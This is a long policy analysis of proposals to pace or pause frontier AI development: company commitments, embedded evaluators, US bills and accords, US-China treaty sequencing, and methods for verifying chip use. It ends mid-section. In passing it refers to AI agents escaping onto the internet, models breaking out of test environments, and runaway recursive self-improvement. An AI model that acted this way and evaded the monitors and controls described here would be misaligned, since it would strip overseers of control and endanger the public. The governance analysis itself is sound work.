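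Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Anthropic did not stop any work as a result. It sold shares to the public on 19 November, and on 30 November Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay to pretraining. Constantin adds that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. These steps may owe something to the threshold, but Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic acted "proactively, to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A rival government could not have predicted from the policy what Anthropic would do.

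### The statements of June and July

Anthropic had already explained in June why it would not stop alone. In the statement by Favaro and Clark, the company said a pause by one laboratory "would not create the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". It also said a joint pause would create a temptation to carry on quietly, because whoever did so "could inherit the lead". Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and that people might one day want one.

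Anthropic asked for agreement on what would start and end a pause and who would oversee it, and promised to bring policymakers, researchers and rival companies together to discuss this. OpenAI, xAI, Alphabet, Meta and the French company Mistral did not immediately say whether they would join. As Quartz and Dawn report, Anthropic's June statement set conditions for a joint pause without committing it to take part in one.

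On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a similar request, called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop" those tools for use on "the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

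The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to have one later. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, found the agreement striking because the companies have so many bitter rivalries.

The statement was easy to sign because it required almost nothing of the signatories and left the work to the government. It is still useful evidence, because chief scientists know more about their own models than outsiders do, and those who signed said publicly that they had no adequate means of slowing the field. The admission is also awkward for companies that have promised in their policies to stop at a threshold.

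### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan began with a commitment that Anthropic could carry out alone. The company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models. They would examine the training process as well as the finished models, because testing a finished model comes too late to stop its training. By November, Amodei had reported that embedded evaluators had begun work.

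He compared the evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He doubts that evaluators could stay independent without that support. He says he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of that while sitting at the next desk and analysing the same data will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that an evaluator on the same pay will be living on money from people invested in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf also cites the blogger SE Gyges, who writes that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

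The little evidence so far partly supports both men. After working inside Anthropic, METR publicly criticised the company for understating how much AI had accelerated its research, which a captured auditor probably would not have done. But METR could not overrule Anthropic's redactions, so it could inform outsiders only within limits the company set, and it had no power to stop anything.

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, the auditor could also notify a company's rivals and refuse it permission to restart. Embedded evaluators would need both powers before one company's failed test could pause the rest. Several companies might fairly readily let evaluators notify rivals. No company has offered the power to refuse a restart, which would let an outsider decide when a company may resume its main business.

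### A pledge by researchers

Researchers could also try to bring about a joint pause without their employers' agreement. Under one proposal, individuals would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers across the frontier companies made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would publish a running count of signatories at each company, with company names disguised, so that signatories could see how close the pledge was to taking effect. The proposal is modeled on a recent moratorium by biologists on creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules.

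In an assurance contract among employees, each signer agrees to stop work only if enough others sign. Signing is less risky than resigning. Even if the count never reached the required number, the public would learn how many researchers were willing to stop. A very low count would weaken the claim that the industry's own staff can restrain it.

The organisers would have to verify where each signatory works without revealing to the employer that they signed. A researcher in the United States on an H-1B work visa who lost their job would have 60 days to find another sponsor. The provisional list of companies includes Alibaba and DeepSeek, and Chinese researchers might face worse than dismissal.

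The trigger for the walkout would also need careful design. If it counted total signatures, a thousand at Anthropic and OpenAI and none at xAI would set it off, and the walkout would hit the companies whose staff worry most. Requiring a minimum number of signatures at each company would prevent this, but it would let the least worried workforce block the walkout. The pledge may also become less effective over time, because a company needs its staff less as AI does more of the research. In the extreme case, a company could continue with little more than its chips.

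### What law adds

A law can bind a company that does not want to take part. Stanton quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since one company's defection would be enough to put the public at risk. A law also removes most of the antitrust problem, because companies that hold back because a statute requires it have not conspired with each other.

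In 2026 the American government held back AI models without a new statute. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. According to Nolan, this happened with few rules and little transparency. So a government that opposes a pause has already stopped individual products, though it has not shown that it can stop training. Companies also can't plan around decisions whose criteria they don't know.

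The administration then tried voluntary agreements. A White House meeting on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and others produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller companies were unhappy with its secrecy. On 29 September, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that he ordered federal agencies to adopt the name the same day.

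The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and problems get fixed
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

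The first layer covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also requires companies to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That wording plainly refers to the summer's escapes.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves, though the signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as the solution.

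The Accord is a weak step towards a pause. It contains no threshold at which anyone must stop, and it gives neither the auditor nor the board committee an explicit power to halt training. However, the companies promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on common tests. The White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). If the companies comply, every frontier developer will have the third layer, and a later law could give those auditors real powers.

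### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei proposed principles for American legislation. The first would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. The second would require testing by government agencies or by organisations they license. The third would require every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators. The fourth is the speed limit on recursive self-improvement, a waiting period before a new model may help to build its successors. The fifth would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

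Only the second principle describes a power to stop work outright. The government could block a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials do not make "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", apparently referring to events of the past summer. This power could amount to a pause for one company, and a regulator could in theory apply it to every company in turn, but Amodei opposes a pause and does not intend that.

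The fourth principle would slow everyone a little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, Lifland's group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. In September, Amodei based his case for pacing on gaining an extra year or two, so most of that time would have to come from the fifth principle, which he states in much less detail. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's waiting period may grow over time.

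None of the five principles depends on other countries. Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls on chips and better security while the domestic rules slow the companies down. He leaves agreement with China to a separate step of his plan. He also wants federal law to set a minimum. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the new rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

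Mowshowitz agrees with both points. He objects to the theory behind them, in which Anthropic leads by example and draws its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety. The company also has to race towards superintelligence to keep that influence. If Anthropic's own safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, encouraging others to match them does little to make up for speeding everyone up.

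### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much development the government could stop.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the bills. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a system of independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with requirements that depended on a developer's size and uniform national standards to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version would no longer displace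 stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a particular dangerous model but could not pause the industry.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A regulator could stop new releases altogether by refusing every application, but companies could still train models and use them to build better ones, so this would not strictly be a pause. A rule that applies at release can miss recursive self-improvement, the danger that worries Amodei most, because it happens inside the company. Blocking releases would still reduce the revenue that pays for the research.

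The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving the government power to pause AI development. It is a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal or external use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used for frontier development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

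The strength of this measure depends on how tight a bound CAISI may require. A bound near zero would in effect be a pause, and a company would surely challenge it in court. Growth in capabilities would also be hard to measure because METR's estimates are so wide, and limits on resources would probably be easier to enforce. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, they would apply from about the end of 2028, whereas Amodei warned in September 2026 of swarms that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

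Hashim and colleagues describe no clause in any of the three bills that makes American limits depend on what other countries do, so each bill would act unilaterally. That matters little when a regulator blocks one dangerous model for a few weeks. It matters more for a tight limit on the whole industry, which would use up the American lead unless China slowed down too. Congress could address this by making the limit tighten when other countries adopt a similar one, so that the law serves as a standing offer to them.

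Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so at least one of these bills may get a vote. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require far more Republican support than a single sponsor. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing. A bill that failed in 2027 could still matter to the next administration, but waiting until then would take up two years in which a staged plan was meant to advance.

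### The charge of self-interest

Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but that it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He argues that Amodei's proposals would require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so rivals would bear the cost of catching up. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares.

The timing of Anthropic's statements is consistent with the charge. The company filed confidentially for its share offering in June and published its statement on a coordinated pause three days later. In September, two weeks after Amodei's first essay, its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". His second essay came eleven days after the offering. Parekh, citing Reuters, says the shares rose about 8% to $98.85 on the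 morning it was published, having fallen below their $83 offer price the week before. OpenAI's Sam Altman, by contrast, delayed his company's offering, saying the company should first be able to "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

The timing proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic published so much about AI risk in 2026 that something was bound to appear near each step of the offering, and a company is legally obliged to warn investors about risks it believes in. Although one morning's trading is a weak basis for any conclusion, the rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect the 14-day wait and the delay to cost much, which would make both weak evidence of sacrifice.

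Anthropic's requests to legislators support Karpf's argument better than the timing does, because the company asked for less in a bill it circulated privately than in its public essays. In June it called for regular risk reports and independent evaluators in its framework for legislation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with federal law overriding state law only within the safety functions that the federal law covered. In October Politico published the draft bill that the company had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market.

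The November principles are stronger, and parts of them would hurt Anthropic. A government that could block internal training could block Anthropic's, and the company would still be exposed to state laws and lawsuits. Karpf also wrote in September that Amodei wanted the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, an idea Amodei has since explicitly rejected. A rule can be good even if it benefits the company proposing it, just as a law requiring aircraft maintenance would benefit an airline that already does it. But Karpf's argument does show that Anthropic should not write the rule. He wants the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, to use its existing powers more aggressively, and he cites its former chair Lina Khan, who has said that it could. The agency could do so without waiting for Congress, though suing a company over harm its products have caused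 is a slow way to control what it trains next.

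## The order of steps in the main plans

A national law doesn't bind other countries, so anyone planning a worldwide slowdown has to decide when other countries join and what must happen before each one does. Amodei would begin with a single company, and PauseAI with any country willing to go first. The research groups MIRI and the AI Futures Project would both begin with the United States and China. Under a fifth plan, states would sign a treaty to audit frontier models and would stop work only if an audit found an unacceptable risk.

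### Starting at home

Amodei's first step is to let outside evaluators work inside a frontier company, which Anthropic has done. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, lists the terms. The evaluators can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact for security, legal or commercial reasons or to protect third parties, but the evaluators can say publicly when a redaction mattered, as METR did in November. According to 龙, in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei told CBS that this could lead to the next step, in which evaluators say what pace they can keep up with and their answer helps set a speed limit for the technology.

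In the second step, regulation would cover every American frontier company, so that none falls behind by slowing down. Meanwhile, the companies would write common standards, and the government would mediate and waive antitrust law. According to Parekh, Amodei prefers checkpoints based on what a model can do. For example, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified alignment properties before release.

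The third step consists of four possible agreements with China, which Amodei ranks by difficulty:

- a ban on using AI for biological weapons, which he considers feasible
- testing before release through a global standards body, which would be hard to enforce
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, with the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missile launchers in the 1970s as its model, which he puts at the edge of the possible
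- a full pause, which he thinks unlikely any time soon

Amodei writes that the steps don't have to happen strictly in order, so the United States could sign the ban on biological weapons before Congress passes anything. A failure at one step therefore doesn't undo the others. If the third step fails altogether, the democracies can still slow down, but only as much as their lead over China allows.

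PauseAI wants individual countries to pause immediately, above all the United States, and suggests that California could do so by itself. It accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long while others continue development. National leaders would therefore meet at a summit and negotiate a treaty for every member of the United Nations to sign. A new agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would then approve each large training run and each release. The 2024 version of the plan aimed to use the series of AI summits that Britain had begun in 2023 to reach this treaty. Governments have kept meeting, but no summit has produced one. The plan has no step between a pause in one country and a treaty among 193 countries, so a country that paused first could wait a long time for others to join it.

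### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues, who wrote the MIRI draft, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead the agreement, but every other state would have to stop too. The two would form an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later but would stay small enough to change the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join because of the two countries' influence and the benefits of membership, such as access to AI infrastructure. Members would deny AI chips to states that refused.

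The full agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 had too little political support at the time, so an appendix describes a staged version. States begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, which are small commitments, and take on heavier ones as political will grows. Scher and colleagues also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the plan, as happened with nuclear weapons. States approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, which cut their long-range arsenals, in 1991. But political will is a vague condition for moving to the next stage, so a government that wanted to stay at the transparency stage could say for years that its public wasn't ready.

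The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. In the group's *AI 2040*, a long scenario offered as a recommendation, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, calls joint regulation the plan's linchpin. Rodriguez and Cox write that the two countries would ban runaway recursive self-improvement and use the decade to solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely. Plan A would let companies in several countries keep building more capable models slowly, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), whereas the MIRI draft would halt frontier development.

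Plan A also prepares for the deal's collapse. Companies would publish their research, so a breakthrough would be harder to hide. Each side would also put its newest computers where the other could reach them, so a state that walked out would risk losing the hardware it needed to win. This protection works only once the computers are in place, so the two sides would have to build early, when they trusted each other least.

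Lifland would have the United States pause unilaterally and negotiate with China for either Plan A or the MIRI draft, which he calls Plan S. He would turn to Plan B only if China refused. The United States would then resume development slowly while trying to slow China down too.

### Pausing only after a failed audit

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and used them to design a conditional treaty. States would sign first and continue developing AI. When a developer passed a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and risk management. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. By early 2025, seven governments or groups of governments had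 such an institute, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. China did not, although several Chinese research bodies formed a counterpart in February 2025.

How often this treaty would stop anyone depends on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe two views. Righetti, whom they cite, assumes that officials must show that a model is dangerous, and he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether AI could help people without expertise to make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who drafted an earlier treaty, would make developers prove that a model is safe.

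The science of evaluation can't yet support either approach well. A model that answers biology questions correctly may still be of little help to an amateur trying to build a biological weapon, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Hardly any model above the threshold could go ahead if developers had to prove safety, while auditors could seldom order a pause if they had to prove danger. Negotiators might leave the burden of proof undecided to get more signatures, but it would then be unclear whether the treaty required a pause.

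| Plan | Who commits first | What the next step waits for | If that does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Anthropic | Regulation in the democracies, then Chinese consent | The democracies slow down by no more than their lead |
| PauseAI's treaty | Any willing country, ideally the United States | A summit that produces a treaty | National pauses stand alone and probably end early |
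| MIRI's staged draft | The United States and China | Enough political will for each heavier commitment | States keep to the cheaper measures |
| Conditional treaty | The states that sign | An audit that finds unacceptable risk | Development continues under audit |
| Plan A | The United States and China, or the United States alone in Lifland's version | A deal that both can verify | Plan B |

### Two powers or a wide coalition

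The NPT is the best precedent for starting with two rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, other states negotiated changes, and the treaty now has 191 parties. But India refused to join a treaty that let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. An AI treaty that American and Chinese officials had written to suit themselves could cause the same resentment. The United States and China would also need some of the countries that might resent it to join early, because Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and Japanese companies are essential to making AI chips.

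A coalition of democracies can start without China. Its members could all adopt a rule like the one Amodei proposed in June. According to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), his proposal would let the state block a model, or reverse its release, if independent assessors found an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three.

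However, most of the leading developers are American, so including the allies would restrict few additional companies. The allies would mainly contribute their control over the chip supply, which is most useful for putting pressure on China. To the Chinese government, a coalition formed to slow AI down could therefore look much like one formed to hold China back. A deal between only the United States and China avoids that suspicion, but it can't begin until both agree, and they are the most suspicious parties.

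### Inspections first or limits first

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification technology made nuclear agreements possible and that similar tools would let the two countries pace AI without naive trust. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. National AI institutes would build the technical capacity at the same time. The MIRI draft puts the search for chips early because inspectors can't check how people use a chip if they don't know where it is.

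Limits on AI development get harder to enforce the longer the parties spend preparing for them. If the parties share information for three years before they limit anything, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips at the start will need about 37 at the end. START took nine years of on-and-off negotiation, and after nine years at that rate the same run would need less than one chip. The trend may not last that long, but even half the rate would be a problem. Scher and colleagues add that governments probably have no large secret AI facilities yet but may build some as they come to see what is at stake.

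One option is to start with limits that need little inspection. In the early 1960s, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. They gave up on a complete ban and in 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, while underground tests stayed legal. An AI agreement could likewise begin by limiting the largest training runs, which need enormous data centres, and leave smaller ones until inspectors had better tools.

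Lifland and PauseAI would freeze AI development first and negotiate afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took this approach to nuclear testing in November 1958, when they stopped their tests during talks on a ban, with no treaty and no inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years. France, which had taken no part, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with a large series of tests it had prepared during the talks. Supporters of an AI freeze can cite the halt as a case of rivals stopping for years on trust alone, while opponents can cite the Soviet return to testing. A state that restarted AI training in secret would also be harder to detect than one that exploded a bomb.

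### When the agreement takes effect

Most treaties take effect only after enough states have ratified them, so negotiators have to decide what counts as enough. The simplest rule is a fixed number of ratifications. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons required 50 and took effect in 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. An AI treaty with the same rule could take effect without the United States or China, and it would then limit almost nobody who builds frontier models.

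Naming the states that must ratify prevents this, but it gives each of them a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban has this problem and still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs. China and the United States signed it but never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. PauseAI's treaty would give 193 states a veto if it waited for every member of the United Nations. The NPT combined the two rules by requiring ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. The MIRI draft and Plan A depend on the United States and China, so a similar rule would suit them, perhaps with fewer than 40 others.

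Negotiators can also count shares of the activity they want to limit. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, needed 11 ratifications to take effect, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the harmful chemicals. For AI, the natural measure would be a share of the world's AI chips. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 75% of them, China 15% and everyone else 10%. If the rule requires 80%, the treaty can start without China as long as the United States and countries with half of the remaining 10% join. If the rule requires 90%, the treaty can't start without both powers, which gives China a veto.

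A rule based on shares can also give a late joiner great bargaining power. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified in 2004 after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. If an AI treaty used shares of chips, states would also have to agree on how many chips each had before they could tell whether the treaty was in force, and that would require at least some inspection first.

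### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

A staged plan makes sense only if the early steps make later ones easier, and there are good reasons to think they can. Inspectors who have worked in a few data centres learn how to inspect more, and governments that have kept small promises may more easily believe each other's larger ones. Tightening an existing rule also takes less political effort than creating it did.

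Protection of the ozone layer developed in this way. The parties to the Vienna Convention of 1985 promised only to cooperate on research and share information, without limiting any chemical. The Montreal Protocol two years later required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and in 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate them by 2000. They could do this quickly because the protocol provided for regular scientific reviews and let them tighten existing limits without negotiating a new treaty. They were also lucky that scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two months after the Vienna meeting, and that chemical companies were able to develop substitutes. It's hard to say how far the first convention would have led otherwise.

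The 1963 test ban supports the other side. Much of the public pressure behind it came from fear of radioactive fallout, which was turning up in milk. When the tests moved underground, the fallout largely stopped and so did most of the protests, so the treaty removed the most popular reason for going further. The United States carried out roughly two-thirds of all its nuclear tests after signing, and negotiators took another 33 years to finish a complete ban. Still, the dispute over inspections had already made a complete ban impossible in 1963, and ending the fallout was worth a great deal in itself.

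Something similar could happen with AI. If a first agreement required better monitoring, and agents no longer escaped onto the internet as they did in July, voters would see fewer accidents and might lose interest while companies continued to automate AI research out of public view. David Sacks's satisfaction with the White House Accord may be an early sign of this.

Early steps can also show the other side how little it needs to offer. Amodei has ranked his four agreements in public, so Chinese negotiators can see that a ban on AI for biological weapons would count as progress and that he doesn't expect a pause. China could sign that ban and decline the rest. A weak step may also make others doubt the motives behind it. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's June statement came close in time to its share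 offering.

The two treaties suggest that it matters whether the first agreement already contains a way to tighten it. The ozone treaty had regular reviews and a procedure for setting stricter limits, while the 1963 treaty had only a statement in its preamble that the parties would keep negotiating. Two cases can't settle this, especially since the industry covered by the ozone treaty was much easier to deal with. But they count in favour of Amodei's waiting period, which an agency could lengthen without a new law, over the Accord, which has no threshold to tighten.

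### If the democracies agree and China does not

Suppose the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea have agreed to slow frontier AI development, but China has refused, and its companies are six months behind and continuing at their present pace.

Amodei's plan lets the coalition delay by up to the length of its lead. If the members want to stay two months ahead, they can delay by four months, either by stopping or by working at three-quarter speed for 16 months. To gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for, the coalition must either widen its lead first or slow China as well, which is why export controls are so important to his plan. If the controls cut China's speed to 0.7 of the coalition's normal pace and the coalition slowed to match, its lead would not shrink. It would then gain a year of delay in 40 months, which is within the three to five years that, according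 to Parekh, he has in mind.

Those controls could make his third step harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead might look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report that considered whether Beijing might move against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, before the lead became durable. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei's plan allows a slowdown only with a large lead, and China has little reason to sign anything that preserves that lead. The ban on AI for biological weapons might still be possible, since it would not set China back in the race, but it would not give the coalition more time.

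If the coalition instead follows Lifland's version of Plan A, it stops while it tries to bring China into a deal. The talks can last at most six months before the coalition loses its lead, and it is unclear whether that is long enough. START took nine years to negotiate, but the 1963 test ban took about ten days once both leaders wanted it. Chinese negotiators would gain by delaying the talks while their companies caught up. The coalition could discourage this by announcing an end date for the stop and extending it only in return for a concession it could check, such as permission to count the chips in one large data centre.

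If the talks fail after three months, somebody has to judge whether China's leaders are determined to race or just bargaining hard. If the judgment is that they will race, the coalition turns to Plan B with three months of its lead left. From then on it does roughly what Amodei would have done from the start. To stay two months ahead, it can delay for only one more month, whereas under Amodei's plan it could still delay for four.

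But the three months of talks also counted as delay, so the total is four months under either plan. When the talks failed, the coalition lost some bargaining power and the choice of when to use those months. Someone who expects safety researchers to learn far more from next year's models would save the months for then. Talks now are a better use of them for someone who sees a fair chance that China will sign, because a deal like the one in Plan A could add ten years.

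## How each side could check the other

A deal between the United States and China could add ten years only if each government could tell whether the other was keeping it. Inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research elsewhere. Methods exist for each of these tasks, some ready now and others still laboratory prototypes. The most thorough methods also reveal the most information to a rival.

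### What an inspector has to establish

Later proposals draw on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which combined three measures. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model parameters held in the chip's memory. Developers would keep records of every training run, detailed enough to prove how the run had produced those parameters. Governments would monitor the chip supply so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock.

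Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four checks, which start from each party's own declaration of its chips and their use:

1. The declared work happened as declared.
2. The declared work obeys the rules.
3. The declared data centres do no undeclared work.
4. No large undeclared data centres exist.

A cheater will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating under the first three checks but only 20% under the fourth, a sensible cheater would build a hidden data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught.

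Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100-class chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in three months, ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. Enforcing that ceiling would therefore require more sensitive methods than most of those Baker and colleagues describe.

### Counting the chips

Accounting for chips starts at the factories because there are so few. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that pattern the most advanced chips, and that a few plants, mostly belonging to Taiwan's TSMC, produce nearly all of those chips. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the plant, and later check random samples in person to confirm they were still where their owners said.

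Inspecting chip plants is one of the verification methods closest to being ready. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate it as highly feasible and think it could start in less than a year, with human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They also think a state would find it very difficult to build a chip supply chain in secret.

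The main weakness is the chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved past export controls. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If inspectors lost track of 1% of 2 million, the missing 20,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, or 10²⁶ in less than five months. Chip accounting alone would have to be very accurate to rule out a hidden project.

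A rival can learn from chip records how much computing power a country has and where it is, but nothing about the country's models. The rival could also use the records to choose military targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the same risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Looking from outside

Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre without its owner's help. An H100-class chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. The waste heat shows up in infrared images. But a site with 1,000 chips needs only 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use.

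Governments can use these methods today, and using them reveals little that rivals don't already see by satellite. Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or spread a training run across many smaller sites.

Power readings may also show what a known site is doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power use pulses. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this pulse at slightly less than once a second, and at about once every two seconds for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. In the paper's model, a site that only answers users' requests has no such pulse. However, power equipment can smooth out the pulse, and operators may have legitimate reasons to install such equipment, since rapid power swings strain the grid.

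### Inspectors on site

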